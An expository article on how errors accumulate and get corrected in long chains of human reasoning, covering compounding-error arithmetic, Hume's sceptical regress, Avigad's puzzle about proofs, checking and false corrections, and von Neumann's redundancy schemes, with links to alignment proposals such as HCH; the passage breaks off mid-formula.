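# Error accumulation and self-correction in long chains of human reasoning

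## The question, and why alignment research asks it

Error accumulation is the build-up of mistakes in a chain of reasoning as the chain grows longer. Self-correction is when a reasoner finds and fixes its own error without being told there is one. If a person derives a result in 5,000 steps and gets one step in 1,000 wrong, the derivation will contain five errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it contains none is below 1%. Yet some proofs and hand calculations of many thousands of steps have turned out sound. Either the people who made them removed most of their errors along the way, or most of the errors did not affect the result.

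### Steps, errors and checks

A step is one inference or operation that a reasoner treats as a unit and that can be right or wrong, such as adding two digits or applying a known theorem. The size of a step is a convention, and a student and a professional will divide the same derivation into different numbers of steps. An error rate per step therefore means little unless what counts as a step is defined. The per-step error rate, ε, is the probability that a given step is wrong when the person first makes it. In the example, ε is 0.001.

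Suppose the person then rereads the whole derivation. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that a check finds. If it is 80% and the person fixes every error found, one of the five errors remains on average. Rereading can also introduce errors, because people sometimes make a false correction, which changes a correct step into a wrong one. The derivation has about 4,995 correct steps, so falsely correcting one in 5,000 of them adds about one error, and the average after checking is two. The residual error rate is the probability that a step is wrong after all checking, which here is two in 5,000, or 0.0004.

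Redundancy means reaching the same result more than once, by repetition or by different routes, so that disagreement exposes an error. Rereading is the simplest form, but someone who has misunderstood a definition will misapply it while writing and overlook the mistake while rereading. Errors that different reasoners or checks tend to share are called correlated errors. Because of them, a second check finds fewer errors than it would if the two checks were independent.

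How a surviving error affects the result is a separate question. The claim that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n can serve as an example. The usual proof factors the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive numbers. At least one of them is even, and exactly one is a multiple of 3.

One writer miscopies a factor on one line but uses the correct factors from the next line on, a harmless slip that most readers will correct without noticing. Another writer tests every n up to 100, finds no exception, and declares the claim proved. Checking a hundred cases doesn't prove the claim for every n, but the claim is true and has a sound proof, so the gap can be repaired. A third writer assumes that two of the three factors are always even and concludes that 12 divides n³ − n. This argument can't be repaired because its conclusion is false: when n = 2, the expression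 equals 6.

People who count errors often combine different kinds, such as flawed steps and false conclusions, into one total. The mix varies by field. In a long calculation, a wrong carry usually makes the final figure wrong. Mathematicians often come to believe a theorem from examples and analogies before proving it, so the theorem may well be true even when the proof is flawed. Counting flawed proofs therefore overstates the number of false theorems, and counting withdrawn theorems understates the number of flawed steps.

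### Goals that refer to very long thought

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want of them. One obstacle is that nobody can write down a full and correct list of what people want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called one way around this "indirect normativity". The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* page defines this as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

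The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a pointer precise. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the first steps, which are to make a mathematical model of a single human brain and specify an environment for it. In that environment the modelled person has powerful resources and as much time as the work needs. Whatever the person settles on fixes the AI's utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. The AI would reason about what the model would conclude without having to run it, as a mathematician can reason about the result of a computation too long to carry out. Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences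 if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

In one sense the modelled person cannot be wrong, because the goal is by definition whatever that person concludes. But people choose this definition because they expect long thought to improve judgment. If the person made a mistake in the fortieth year of reflection and never corrected it, that expectation would fail, but the conclusion would still define the goal and the AI would pursue it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and alignment, describes a related idea. It identifies what is right with what we would decide if we knew more, understood ourselves better and had time for more arguments, provided that the arguments "weren't hacking my brain". This condition explicitly guards against one way reasoning can go wrong, since a person with time for more arguments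 also has more time to encounter a bad one that persuades them.

### Considered judgment

In a later proposal, *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano replaced the single immense stretch of thought with a recursive definition. A person spends a few days on a question Q with all the normal tools, including conversation, programming and experiment. The person can also ask an oracle, J, any further question Q′, and it immediately returns what the person would have written after spending the same few days on Q′ with access to J.

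R[Q, J] is the answer the person gives to question Q when the oracle is J, and R[J] is the whole set of such answers. The oracle J reflects the person's considered judgment if J = R[J], meaning that the person can consult J, think for a few days, and reach the answer J would have given anyway. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J may answer at random, but it does not guarantee that this J is a good one.

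Chess shows how the definition can turn a few days of work into something much larger. Suppose the person is asked whether White can force a win from some position. They list White's legal moves and ask J about the position after each. The copy of the person who receives one of those positions does the same, and so on down to checkmates, which anyone can recognise. Drawn games need some care, so that the questions do not run in a circle. If every copy does its step correctly, then by induction the answer to the original question is correct too.

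Another of Christiano's examples is closer to the 5,000-step derivation. To do a long computation, the person carries out one step and asks J for the result of the rest. Done this way, the derivation takes 5,000 people in a line, each with days to spend on one step. None of them is tired, and each can check the step as often as seems useful, so ε might fall far below 0.001. But each person also passes up the answer from below, so one wrong answer anywhere in the line reaches the top unless someone along the way has reason to doubt it.

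Christiano recognized the difficulty and compared it to computing in the presence of errors, where the critical question is whether the correcting step adds more errors than it removes. In the vocabulary above, the question is whether false corrections outnumber true ones. His "intuition" was that people who proceed carefully can remove errors faster than they introduce them. This is an empirical claim about people, and he offered no measurement to support it.

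He considered that the answer might depend on who is thinking. A four-year-old with access to a four-year-old's considered judgment would still play terrible chess. An adult, he thought, would probably play a perfect game, because an adult knows to ask how to approach a question and has time to use the reply. If there is such a threshold, it may apply to reliability. A reasoner above some level of care would correct more errors than it introduces, while more thinking would only make a less careful reasoner's answers worse. But chess is easier to reason about than most questions about values, because its rules determine what counts as a mistake and few of those questions have such rules.

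### HCH: many short thinkers

The best-known version of the idea is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without limit. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

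Nobody in this tree of copies thinks for long. Hugh might spend an hour or a day on his question, and so might every copy, though the total may come to many lifetimes. There are good reasons to trade one long thinker for many short ones:

- It is unclear what "a person who thinks for 10,000 years" even refers to. No one has lived so long, and such a person might drift away from the values that made them worth consulting. A day of Hugh's work is an ordinary thing.
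- Researchers can observe a day of Hugh's work. They can hand him a question and some answers from the machine, record what he writes, and train a system on the record. They have no way to record the last century of a 10,000-year meditation.
- Each copy returns a stated answer to a stated question, which makes the whole a modular argument, that is, an argument divided into parts with clearly stated results, each of which a person can check without the rest.

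The drawback is that every problem has to be divided into pieces small enough for one sitting. In the discussion beneath Christiano's post, a commenter gives the example of Hugh facing a conjecture he cannot prove. Hugh sees that proving three lemmas (smaller results on the way to the main one) would be enough, and sends each lemma to a copy of himself. A copy who is stuck asks for lemmas of its own. The scheme works only if each Hugh does some of the work himself, because if Hugh forwards his question unchanged, each copy will do the same and no one will ever work on it.

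How far this could go is guesswork. Another commenter asked what a tree could achieve with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thought each. If everyone used every query, it would hold about 1.1 billion person-days, or some three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from not having calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass on references to one another's work, but he added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Whatever the tree could achieve, at a hundred steps a day and an ε of 0.001, the copies would make about 110 million errors in their first drafts.

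They would also be errors of a particular sort. Every node in the tree is Hugh. When a copy of Hugh checks another copy's work, a fallacy that takes in one of them is likely to take in the other, and so errors in HCH are about as correlated as errors can be. A scientific community also has shared blind spots, but it has rivals too, and people with different training. (Later work on amplifying the reliability of such trees, and the wider objections to HCH, belong with the proposals for extending human deliberation with AI.)

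### Two questions, and what bears on them

Does human reasoning stay reliable at these lengths? We can use probability theory to calculate how many errors will remain for a given ε, detection rate and rate of false correction, but not to find those rates. Experiments on individuals, reviewers and groups can measure them, though mostly on tasks that last minutes or hours. For much longer chains, we have to turn to the history of large hand-made tables and very long proofs, where historians can count only the errors that someone eventually found. Formal proofs help with this problem. They are written entirely in a formal language so that a program can check every step, and mathematicians who rewrite an accepted proof in this form can discover errors that human readers missed. But they seldom choose which proofs to rewrite at random.

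This evidence comes mainly from arithmetic, mathematics and similar subjects, where people can usually agree on what counts as a mistake. Reflection on what is worth wanting has no comparable check. A good record in mathematics would show that people can keep a long chain of reasoning sound when errors are detectable in principle, but extending that conclusion to ethics would still require an argument.

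Would a system trained to imitate people inherit whatever keeps their reasoning reliable? The question arises because no one can build the oracle J or the tree of Hughs directly, so the practical proposals replace the person with a predictor. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, the machine keeps a log of questions and answers, and answers 99% of new questions by predicting what the person would have written. The person answers the remaining 1%, and those answers are added to the log. Christiano defines a similar version of HCH, in which an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm's predictions. This is imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour or text. Each predicted answer could be wrong because the person would have erred or because the system predicted the person's answer incorrectly.

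Christiano noticed that a predictor could score well and still be useless. If the training questions are random files, nearly all of them are garbage, and the predictor could be right on 99.999% of them while getting every meaningful question wrong. He proposed drawing the training questions from the predictor's own forecast of what people will actually ask. Corrections raise a similar worry. At an ε of 0.001, only one step in a thousand contains an error to correct, and the published version of an argument usually omits the corrections. A system could therefore match human text almost everywhere and still fail at the rare points where a careful person stops and goes back.

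Two bodies of work bear on this question. The theory of imitation learning deals with how a copy's small departures from the original grow over a long run, and experiments test whether language models find and repair their own errors. The experiments measure self-correction directly, but only in particular models, most of which have had training beyond imitation, so a success does not show that imitation was enough. Trials in which people split a problem among many helpers, human or machine, who each see only a small part of it, bear on both questions.

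Long human arguments may be reliable even if an imitation of a single human reasoner would not be. Suppose these arguments hold up mainly because of referees, rival groups and decades of use, and the individual reasoner's care contributes little. Then a perfect imitation of one careful person, and every copy of it, would lack most of what made the arguments reliable.

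## How small errors compound along a chain

If each step in a chain has probability ε of being wrong, and errors are independent, then all n steps are right with probability (1 − ε)^n. For small ε this is close to e^(−εn), because the natural logarithm of 1 − ε is approximately −ε. The product εn is the average number of errors in the chain. A chain of 100 steps with a 1% error rate is therefore about as likely to contain an error as a chain of 1,000 steps with a 0.1% error rate. Both contain one error on average and have about a 37% chance of containing none.

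Chance that a chain contains no error:

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 400 steps | 700 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 1.8% | 0.09% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 67% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 96% | 93% | 61% |
| 0.002% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 90% |

In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad (2019) imagines a reader who misjudges 1% of the steps in a proof, and gives the figures for 100 and 400 steps. Viteri (2020) notes in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that at an error rate of 0.1% per step, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely to have failed than not.

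For a 90% chance of getting through 5,000 steps without an error, ε can be at most about one in 47,000. For a 99% chance, it can be at most about one in 500,000. Every person in Christiano's line of 5,000 would have to be that reliable. The formula also applies after checking, with the residual error rate in place of ε. For the person who reread a derivation, cutting the error rate from 0.001 to 0.0004 raised the chance of an error-free result from 0.7% to 14%.

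### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The result depends on every step.
- Errors are independent, so one error makes another neither more nor less likely.
- The error rate is the same from the first step to the last.
- Nobody corrects anything.

In real derivations, the result often doesn't depend on every step. If only 1,000 of the 5,000 steps bear on the result, the chance that no error touches it is 37%. That chance is higher still when several lines of argument support the same claim. Correcting errors can change the chance even more, and the next section covers both effects.

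Whether errors are independent matters less when they are very rare. In a chain of n steps, each with error probability ε, the chance of at least one error is at most εn, even if the errors are correlated. If ε is 0.00002, a chain of 5,000 steps therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing no errors. When εn is 5, the bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1, and the chance of an error-free chain depends heavily on how the errors are related.

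Suppose nine in ten derivations come from people who understand the definitions and err once in 10,000 steps. The tenth comes from someone who has misread a definition and errs 91 times in 10,000. The average is still one error in 1,000 steps, but about 55% of 5,000-step derivations are now free of errors, compared with 0.7% if everyone erred at the average rate. This is because most of the errors fall in the tenth with the misread definition, which have about 45 errors each.

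One mistake can also lead to others. For example, someone who drops a minus sign may adjust later lines to fit. If the error rate rises to 1% after the first mistake, and a 5,000-step derivation still averages five errors, the rate before the first mistake must be only about 0.004%. About 81% of derivations then contain no errors, and the rest average about 27 each.

When errors cluster, a chain can be flawless much more often than its average error count suggests. Errors in HCH would probably cluster, so the tree would be free of errors more often than its average suggests, but when errors did occur, they would occur in many places at once.

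Fatigue raises the error rate as a chain goes on. If errors are still independent, the chance of completing the chain without one depends only on the sum of the rates over all the steps. A person whose error rate rises steadily from 0.0005 to 0.0015 over 5,000 steps makes five errors on average and has a 0.7% chance of making none, the same as at a constant rate of 0.001. But an experimenter who watched only the first 500 steps would measure a rate of about 0.00055 and predict a 6% chance of an error-free derivation, which is about nine times too high. If the person kept tiring at the same pace, 10,000 steps would contain fifteen errors on average, rather than the ten expected from doubling the count for 5,000. Most experiments on reasoning are short, so this is a practical problem for anyone using them to draw conclusions about long chains.

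### Half-lives, and why a falling rate can mislead

In statistics, the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If that rate is constant, the probability of having avoided failure halves over a fixed interval, called the half-life. At an error rate ε of 0.001 per step, the half-life is about 693 steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to AI systems, measuring a task's length by how long it takes a human. Under the model, doubling the length squares the probability of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord called the evidence for a constant rate only suggestive, but also proposed the model as a baseline. A measured rate that rose or fell during a task might hint at what the system was doing wrong or right.

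People seem to become more reliable the further they get into such tasks, rather than failing at a constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a fit by Hamilton in which the success rate follows exp(−(t/s)^κ), where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. A constant failure rate would give κ = 1. Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for humans, which means that if people succeed at a task 50% of the time, they would succeed at one twice as long 41% of the time.

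Zhao explains how the average error rate can fall along a chain even if nobody becomes more careful. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with one error in 10,000 steps, and half are hard, with one in 100. The average rate starts at about 0.5%. After 1,000 steps, nearly everyone who has not yet made an error is working on an easy task, so the average rate among them is 0.01%, a fiftyfold drop. Zhao proves that many success curves of the observed kind could come from tasks that each have a constant error rate, or even from tasks whose error rate rises as the work goes on.

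Repeating each task can separate these cases. If every task has its own constant rate, the chance of succeeding twice at a given length equals the chance of succeeding once at double the length, however much the rates differ between tasks. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding twice is more likely than succeeding once at double the length. The two attempts must be independent, which is hard to arrange with people because they remember the first. Zhao ran this test on AI agents. A constant rate is at least a reasonable first description for language models, since *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that it fitted better than two rival curves in 28 of 36 pairings of model and task.

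The observed curve for humans therefore doesn't settle whether people correct themselves as they go. The long tasks they finish may simply have been the easier ones.

### Hume on long accounts

Worries about long chains of reasoning are much older than these models. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume observes that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them are fallible. He concludes that we should treat our reason as a kind of cause that normally produces truth but sometimes fails, and judge how far to trust it by its record of successes and failures.

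Hume's example is a merchant's accounts. No merchant relies on the accountant's skill alone for a long account, because that skill makes a correct result only probable, and how probable depends on the accountant's experience and the length of the account. Merchants get further security from the way they structure the accounts. Hume then extends the argument to short sums. Anyone can break a long sum into additions of two numbers, and nobody can name the length at which certainty gives way to probability. If every single addition were certain, the total would be certain too. Since the total is not certain, Hume concludes that the single additions are not certain either.

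This is the compounding formula in reverse. A long chain can be doubtful only if ε is above zero somewhere, but ε may be very small. A merchant who is 99% sure of a total built from 1,000 additions can be 99.999% sure of each one, on average. Hume's conclusion that all knowledge "degenerates into probability" seems fair for arithmetic, provided one adds that the probability can be extremely high. The Hume scholar Peter Millican accepts this part of the argument for his purposes in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, though he notes that truths we grasp immediately, without calculating, may be exceptions.

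### Doubts about doubts

Hume then makes a different and far more destructive argument, which applies even to short calculations. Millican illustrates it with someone who has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the solution is wrong. Their records show that they get such equations right 95% of the time, so insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to them. But the 95% estimate also comes from a fallible mind. According to Hume, they are rationally obliged to doubt that estimate too, then to doubt their assessment of that doubt, and so on without end. Each new doubt weakens the original belief until nothing is left of it.

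Hume did not think anyone actually ends up believing nothing. After a doubt or two the mind is straining, and further doubts have little effect on it. He took this as evidence that belief is closer to feeling than to reasoning.

Many of Hume's readers have understood the argument as a multiplication. If every level of doubt leaves 95% of the confidence below it, less than half remains after 14 levels. This is the same formula as before, (1 − ε)^n, but n now counts doubts instead of steps. Millican traces to the philosopher Thomas Reid, in 1785, the objection that a quantity can shrink forever without shrinking to nothing. For example, doubts of a tenth, a hundredth, a thousandth and so on would leave about 89% of the original confidence.

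Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, call this kind of objection irrelevant because it covers only exceptional cases, and Hume was plainly describing a continual loss. But Hume says that the belief must perish however small each loss is, which is mathematically false. His defenders can reply that our doubts about ever more abstract judgments are unlikely to shrink fast enough for the belief to survive.

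Peijnenburg and Atkinson think the multiplication itself is the mistake. Let A be the claim that the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 add up to 500,500, and let B be the claim that A is at least 75% likely, given how well the person calculates. Even if B is false, A may still be true. The probability of A therefore has two parts:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Multiplying the probabilities along a chain leaves out the chance that a claim is true even if the claim supporting it is false. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.5 if B is false, and that the same two probabilities apply at every higher level. If B is certain, confidence in A is 0.9. Doubt about B lowers it to 0.86, doubt about the claim supporting B lowers it to 0.844, and as more levels are added it approaches 5/6. If the two probabilities are instead 0.8 and 0.3, and the top claim has even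 odds, confidence in A rises from 0.55 towards 0.6 as levels are added. In both examples, each further level changes confidence in A less than the one before.

The two numbers are a, the chance that a claim is true if the judgment above it is sound, and b, the chance that it is true if that judgment is unsound. When a and b are the same at every level, confidence settles at b/(1 − a + b). With a held at 0.9, this is 5/6 if b is 0.5, as before, but one half if b is 0.1 and zero if b is zero.

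Probability theory may not have refuted Hume, because the correct formula can still give a value of one half, which amounts to the "total extinction of belief" he predicted. Millican points out that Hume measured belief on a scale where zero means indifference, whereas on the modern scale zero means certainty that the claim is false and one half means indifference. Avoiding Hume's conclusion requires the further assumption that people who misjudge their own reliability are still fairly likely to have the right answer. That is plausible for the sum of the first thousand numbers, because overrating one's arithmetic does not make the sum wrong.

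The corresponding premise usually fails in a long calculation, where b is the chance that the work is back on track one step after it was wrong. A wrong carry does not normally correct itself, so b is near zero and the chance of a correct total is again about (1 − ε)^n, the product of the chances of getting each step right. The modern reply can stop the regress of doubts, but it does not reassure Hume's merchant unless something in the process corrects wrong results.

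Millican's simpler objection is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to begin the regress. To assess the 95% estimate, the person would need a record of how accurate their past estimates of their own reliability had been. Few people have such a record, and hardly anyone has one for the next level up. If the record showed that 92% was nearer the truth, the fair price of insurance would rise from $50 to $80, but the solution to the equation would stay the same. Someone worried about the solution should check it by putting it back into the equation.

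Perhaps this is what Hume meant by a new judgment. In *Seven Theses Concerning Hume's Skepticism with Regard to Reason*, Ressler (2007) argues that the repeated judgments are new checks of the calculation, then checks of those checks, and that no one needs to put a number on their reliability. Ressler leaves open whether Hume's conclusion would then follow, but it is hard to see how it could. Suppose a person is 95% sure of a result and rechecks it by a method that finds 80% of errors and raises no false alarms. If the recheck finds nothing, the person should now be about 99% sure. A worse method would raise their confidence by less, but it would not lower it. Near the start of the same section, Hume says that a mathematician grows more confident each time he runs over his proofs, and more confident still when his friends approve of them.

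### Avigad's puzzle

The problem of long chains is especially sharp in mathematics. On what Avigad calls the standard view, a proof in a journal is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof. But a formal proof of even a straightforward result about whole numbers can take thousands of inferences, and a single wrong one invalidates it. The journal article leaves nearly all of these inferences out. A referee who accepts the article is in effect vouching that a long formal proof, which nobody has seen, could be written without error. The difficulty is explaining how an informal proof can justify that much confidence.

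Mathematicians evidently judge many proofs correctly, although even a short paper may contain hundreds of inferences, and judging each one is complex and fallible. The paper also relies on earlier theorems, whose proofs may contain errors. Leaving details out of a proof seems to make it harder to check, because if readers cannot reliably check a full formal proof, they can hardly do better with a sketch.

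Avigad's figure of one misjudged step in a hundred is an illustration, not a measured rate, but the puzzle would remain at a much lower rate. At one error per 10,000 steps, a formal proof of 5,000 steps has a 61% chance of being error-free. If a theorem rests on ten such proofs, the chance that all ten are error-free is 0.7%.

The computer scientist Andrzej Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, draws a more radical conclusion from the length of formal proofs. He argues that, given present knowledge, no link between an ordinary proof and a formal one could add to our confidence in a theorem, even in principle. He also examines psychological and social reasons for belief. Avigad keeps formal proof as the standard of correctness and looks for the habits that let mathematicians meet it.

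Pelc's view changes what a referee vouches for, but an ordinary proof is also a chain of fallible steps, so the same arithmetic applies. If published theorems are sound much more often than the table predicts for any realistic ε, at least one of the four assumptions must be wrong about how mathematicians work.

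## How checking and redundancy limit errors

The compounding formula assumes that nobody corrects errors and that the result depends on every step. People who do long calculations or proofs usually break both assumptions on purpose by checking their work and deriving the same result more than once. Without checking, the 5,000-step derivation with an error rate ε of 0.001 per step contains five errors on average and has a 0.7% chance of containing none.

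### Repeated checks

Suppose a checker finds 80% of the errors, the author fixes them all, and nobody introduces new ones. The residual error rate falls to 0.0002, and the chance of an error-free derivation rises to about 37%. A second check that finds 80% of the remaining errors raises that chance to about 82%.

If each step of a derivation has an error rate ε, and each of k checks finds a share d of the errors that reach it, the residual error rate per step is ε(1 − d)^k. The expected number of errors grows in proportion to the derivation's length, but each further check that finds 80% of the remaining errors divides that number by five. A derivation of 25,000 steps then needs only one more check than one of 5,000 steps to have the same expected number of errors.

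This calculation assumes the checks are independent. If the second checker misses everything the first missed, the chance stays at 37%. Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose no checker can see one error in ten, perhaps because they all learned the same wrong version of a theorem. A checker who catches 80% of all errors must then catch about 89% of the visible ones.

Chance that the 5,000-step derivation contains no error:

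| Number of checks | Independent checks | One error in ten invisible to all | All checks miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 82% | 57% | 37% |
| 3 | 96% | 60% | 37% |
| 4 | 99% | 61% | 37% |

In the middle case, the chance of an error-free derivation never rises above 61%, because an average of half an error escapes every check. The second checker finds only 44% of the remaining errors, although the same person would find 80% in a fresh derivation. The detection rate of one check is therefore not enough to predict how many errors two checks will catch. That also requires measuring how often checkers miss the same errors, as some experiments on reviewers and groups have done.

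### False corrections

Let f be the probability that a checker changes a correct step into a wrong one. After one check, the error rate is

ε(1 − d) + (1 − ε)f

The first term is the number of errors the checker missed, and the second is the number the checker added. In the earlier example, where f was one in 5,000, a single check left two errors on average. A second check by someone with the same habits leaves 1.4, and further checks bring the average down towards 1.25 but never below it. Repeated checking therefore never raises the chance of an error-free derivation above about 29%.

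If a checker fixes a fraction d of the errors in a draft and spoils a fraction f of the correct steps, repeated checking brings the error rate to f/(d + f), whatever it was at the start. Checking improves drafts with a higher error rate than this and worsens those with a lower one. Suppose a careful author makes half an error on average in 5,000 steps, which gives a 61% chance of having made none. A checker who fixes 80% of errors and spoils one correct step in 5,000 will remove 0.4 errors on average and add one, so the chance of an error-free draft drops to 33%. If the checker instead spoils one correct step in 1,000, even a draft that starts with five errors ends up with about six.

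Christiano asked whether the correcting step in considered judgment adds more errors than it removes. The answer depends on both the checker and the state of the draft, since the same checker can improve rough work and damage polished work. Even rare false corrections matter. For repeated checking to give a 90% chance of an error-free derivation, a checker who finds 80% of errors must spoil no more than about one correct step in 59,000.

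One defence that takes little effort is for the checker only to mark suspect steps, leaving the author to redo them. In the example with f at one in 5,000, the checker marks about five steps, four of them wrong and one right. If the author gets redone steps wrong at the usual rate of one in 1,000, the redone steps will almost certainly all be right, and one error remains on average instead of two. The defence fails if the author defers to the checker or repeats the original mistake.

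### Testing part by part

Some results can be tested far more reliably than they can be derived. For example, substituting a solution back into its equation shows whether the solution is right, but doesn't locate the mistake if it is wrong. Suppose the 5,000-step derivation ends with a perfect test of this kind, and the person starts over whenever the result fails. They will need about 149 attempts on average, or 744,000 steps.

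If the derivation is instead divided into 100 parts of 50 steps each, with a perfect test after every part, each attempt at a part has a 95% chance of success, and a failure wastes only 50 steps. The average total is then about 5,260 steps. With a test every m steps, a derivation of n steps takes n/(1 − ε)^m steps on average, so the average grows exponentially with the length of a part but only linearly with the length of the whole. Doubling the derivation to 10,000 steps doubles the average to about 10,500 steps, while with a single test at the end the average rises to 221 million.

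Tests also take time, so they can be too frequent. If each test takes as much work as ten steps, it is best to test about every 95 steps, and the total work equals about 6,080 steps.

Perfect tests are rare, and dividing an argument into parts doesn't make a weak test stronger. If the test after each part detects only 80% of faulty parts, the person finishes in about 5,200 steps but has only a 36% chance of an error-free derivation, almost the same as after a single check of the whole. Adding a perfect test at the end, with a fresh start after each failure, raises the average to about 14,400 steps and guarantees an error-free derivation. Without the tests along the way, the average would be 744,000 steps, so mediocre intermediate tests are very useful when there is a good one at the end.

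Redoing part of an argument limits errors only if each attempt has a new chance of success. A person who has misunderstood a definition will fail the same test for the same reason every time. The argument must also divide into parts that can be checked separately, and not every argument does.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Where no test exists, people can still do the work several times and compare the results. John von Neumann worked out what this can achieve for machines in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He studied how to build a reliable machine from simple parts that pass on yes-or-no signals, when each part fails at random with a fixed probability.

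His basic device receives three copies of a signal and passes on the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, and the errors are independent, at least two are wrong with probability

3ε² − 2ε³

If three people work out every step of the derivation and adopt the majority answer before moving on, the error rate per step, ε, falls from 0.001 to about 0.000003. The chance of an error-free derivation rises to 98.5%, but the three people must work out 15,000 steps in total.

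Two people are often enough to catch accidental errors, because people who get a sum wrong by accident usually get different wrong totals. In von Neumann's machines, two wrong signals always agree, because a signal can be wrong in only one way. If two people each err about once in 1,000 steps and compare answers after every step, they would disagree about ten times in 5,000 steps and redo those steps. The chance that they ever both err on the same step is about 0.5%, and even then their answers would probably differ.

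Comparing step by step matters. If three people each complete the whole derivation and compare only the final results, at least two of them will have an error-free derivation about once in 7,400 trials, which is less often than one person working alone. A majority vote makes whichever outcome was more likely for each voter even more likely. Voting on each step therefore helps, because each person is usually right about a single step, but voting on the final result hurts, because each person usually makes a mistake somewhere in 5,000 steps.

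The part that takes the vote can also fail. If it does so with probability v, the output is wrong with probability

v + (1 − 2v)(3ε² − 2ε³)

which is never less than v. If the person who compares the three answers slips once in 1,000 comparisons, the tripled work buys nothing. If they slip once in 100,000, the chance of an error-free derivation is 94%. Redundancy pays when comparing answers is much more reliable than producing them. That is plausible for columns of digits, and less so for two essays that may or may not reach the same conclusion.

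Von Neumann could not rely on a better voter because the voting parts in his machines fail as often as the others, so he aimed to stop errors from accumulating. His example of accumulation is a memory loop that keeps repeating a pulse. After s cycles, the loop's advantage over a coin toss is multiplied by (1 − 2v)^s, so its content eventually becomes unrelated to what it stored. Peijnenburg and Atkinson's formula gives the same result, with confidence settling at one half when a is 1 − v and b is v.

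Repeated majority votes keep the signal from decaying to a coin toss if v, the rate at which each part fails, is below one sixth. The signal's error rate then settles slightly above v. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time can keep the error rate at about 10% indefinitely. If v is one sixth or higher, the voting parts fail so often that the signal still decays to a coin toss.

To compute, a machine must combine signals as well as preserve them. When a part combines three different signals, an error in any one of them can spoil its output, so the error rate can roughly triple at each operation. Von Neumann therefore alternated operations with votes, and proved that errors stay under control if parts fail less than 0.73% of the time. With parts that fail once in 1,000 operations, the final answer is wrong about 0.4% of the time, however long the computation. The 0.73% threshold is specific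 to his construction, but no majority scheme of this type can tolerate a failure rate above one sixth.

But the construction roughly triples the number of parts for each operation added to the chain. A computation 160 operations deep would need about 2 × 10^76 parts, which von Neumann estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. He called the procedure impractical and devised a second one, in which a bundle of many lines carries each signal. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of its lines are active and no if at most 7% are. After every operation, a layer of majority votes brings the lines closer to full agreement.

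Von Neumann's design replaces each line in a machine with a bundle of lines, which makes the machine larger by a fixed multiple. If parts fail 0.5% of the time, the chance that an operation on bundles goes wrong falls from about 3% with 1,000 lines per bundle to about three in ten billion with 10,000. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 lines per bundle to run eight hours between errors. Gács (1986) observes that reliable computation from unreliable parts requires massive parallelism, and that stored information decays unless something actively maintains it. Textbooks, lectures and new proofs may do this maintenance for a theorem that a community keeps using.

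### When the copies fail together

Von Neumann derived all his thresholds by assuming that failures are independent, though he called this assumption unrealistic. If the three copies of a signal can fail together, he could guarantee only that the majority's error rate is at most the sum of the three copies' error rates and the voter's own. This bound is higher than the error rate of a single copy, so voting may not reduce errors.

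He guarded against one source of dependence between errors. When a signal splits into three lines, all three are right or wrong together, so a vote among them could not correct an error. His design therefore shuffles the lines of each bundle before every vote, so that the lines being compared come from different sources. Without the shuffling, a machine whose outputs feed back into its inputs could preserve a mistake indefinitely. He did not attempt the calculation for parts whose failure rates depend on their inputs or their history.

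Suppose that three people vote on every step, and that one error in ten is one all three make in the same way. These shared errors lower the chance of an error-free derivation from 98.5% to 60%. Adding more voters can raise it only to 61%, the same limit that applied to checkers with a shared blind spot. Three copies of Hugh voting on a step would presumably share far more than one error in ten. The limit also applies to voting among AI agents.

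### Several routes to one result

A different route to the result may expose errors that repetition would miss. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo compare a single chain of 2k steps with two separate chains of k steps, either of which would be enough to establish the result. The single chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(2k). Both short chains fail with probability

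(1 − (1 − ε)^k)²

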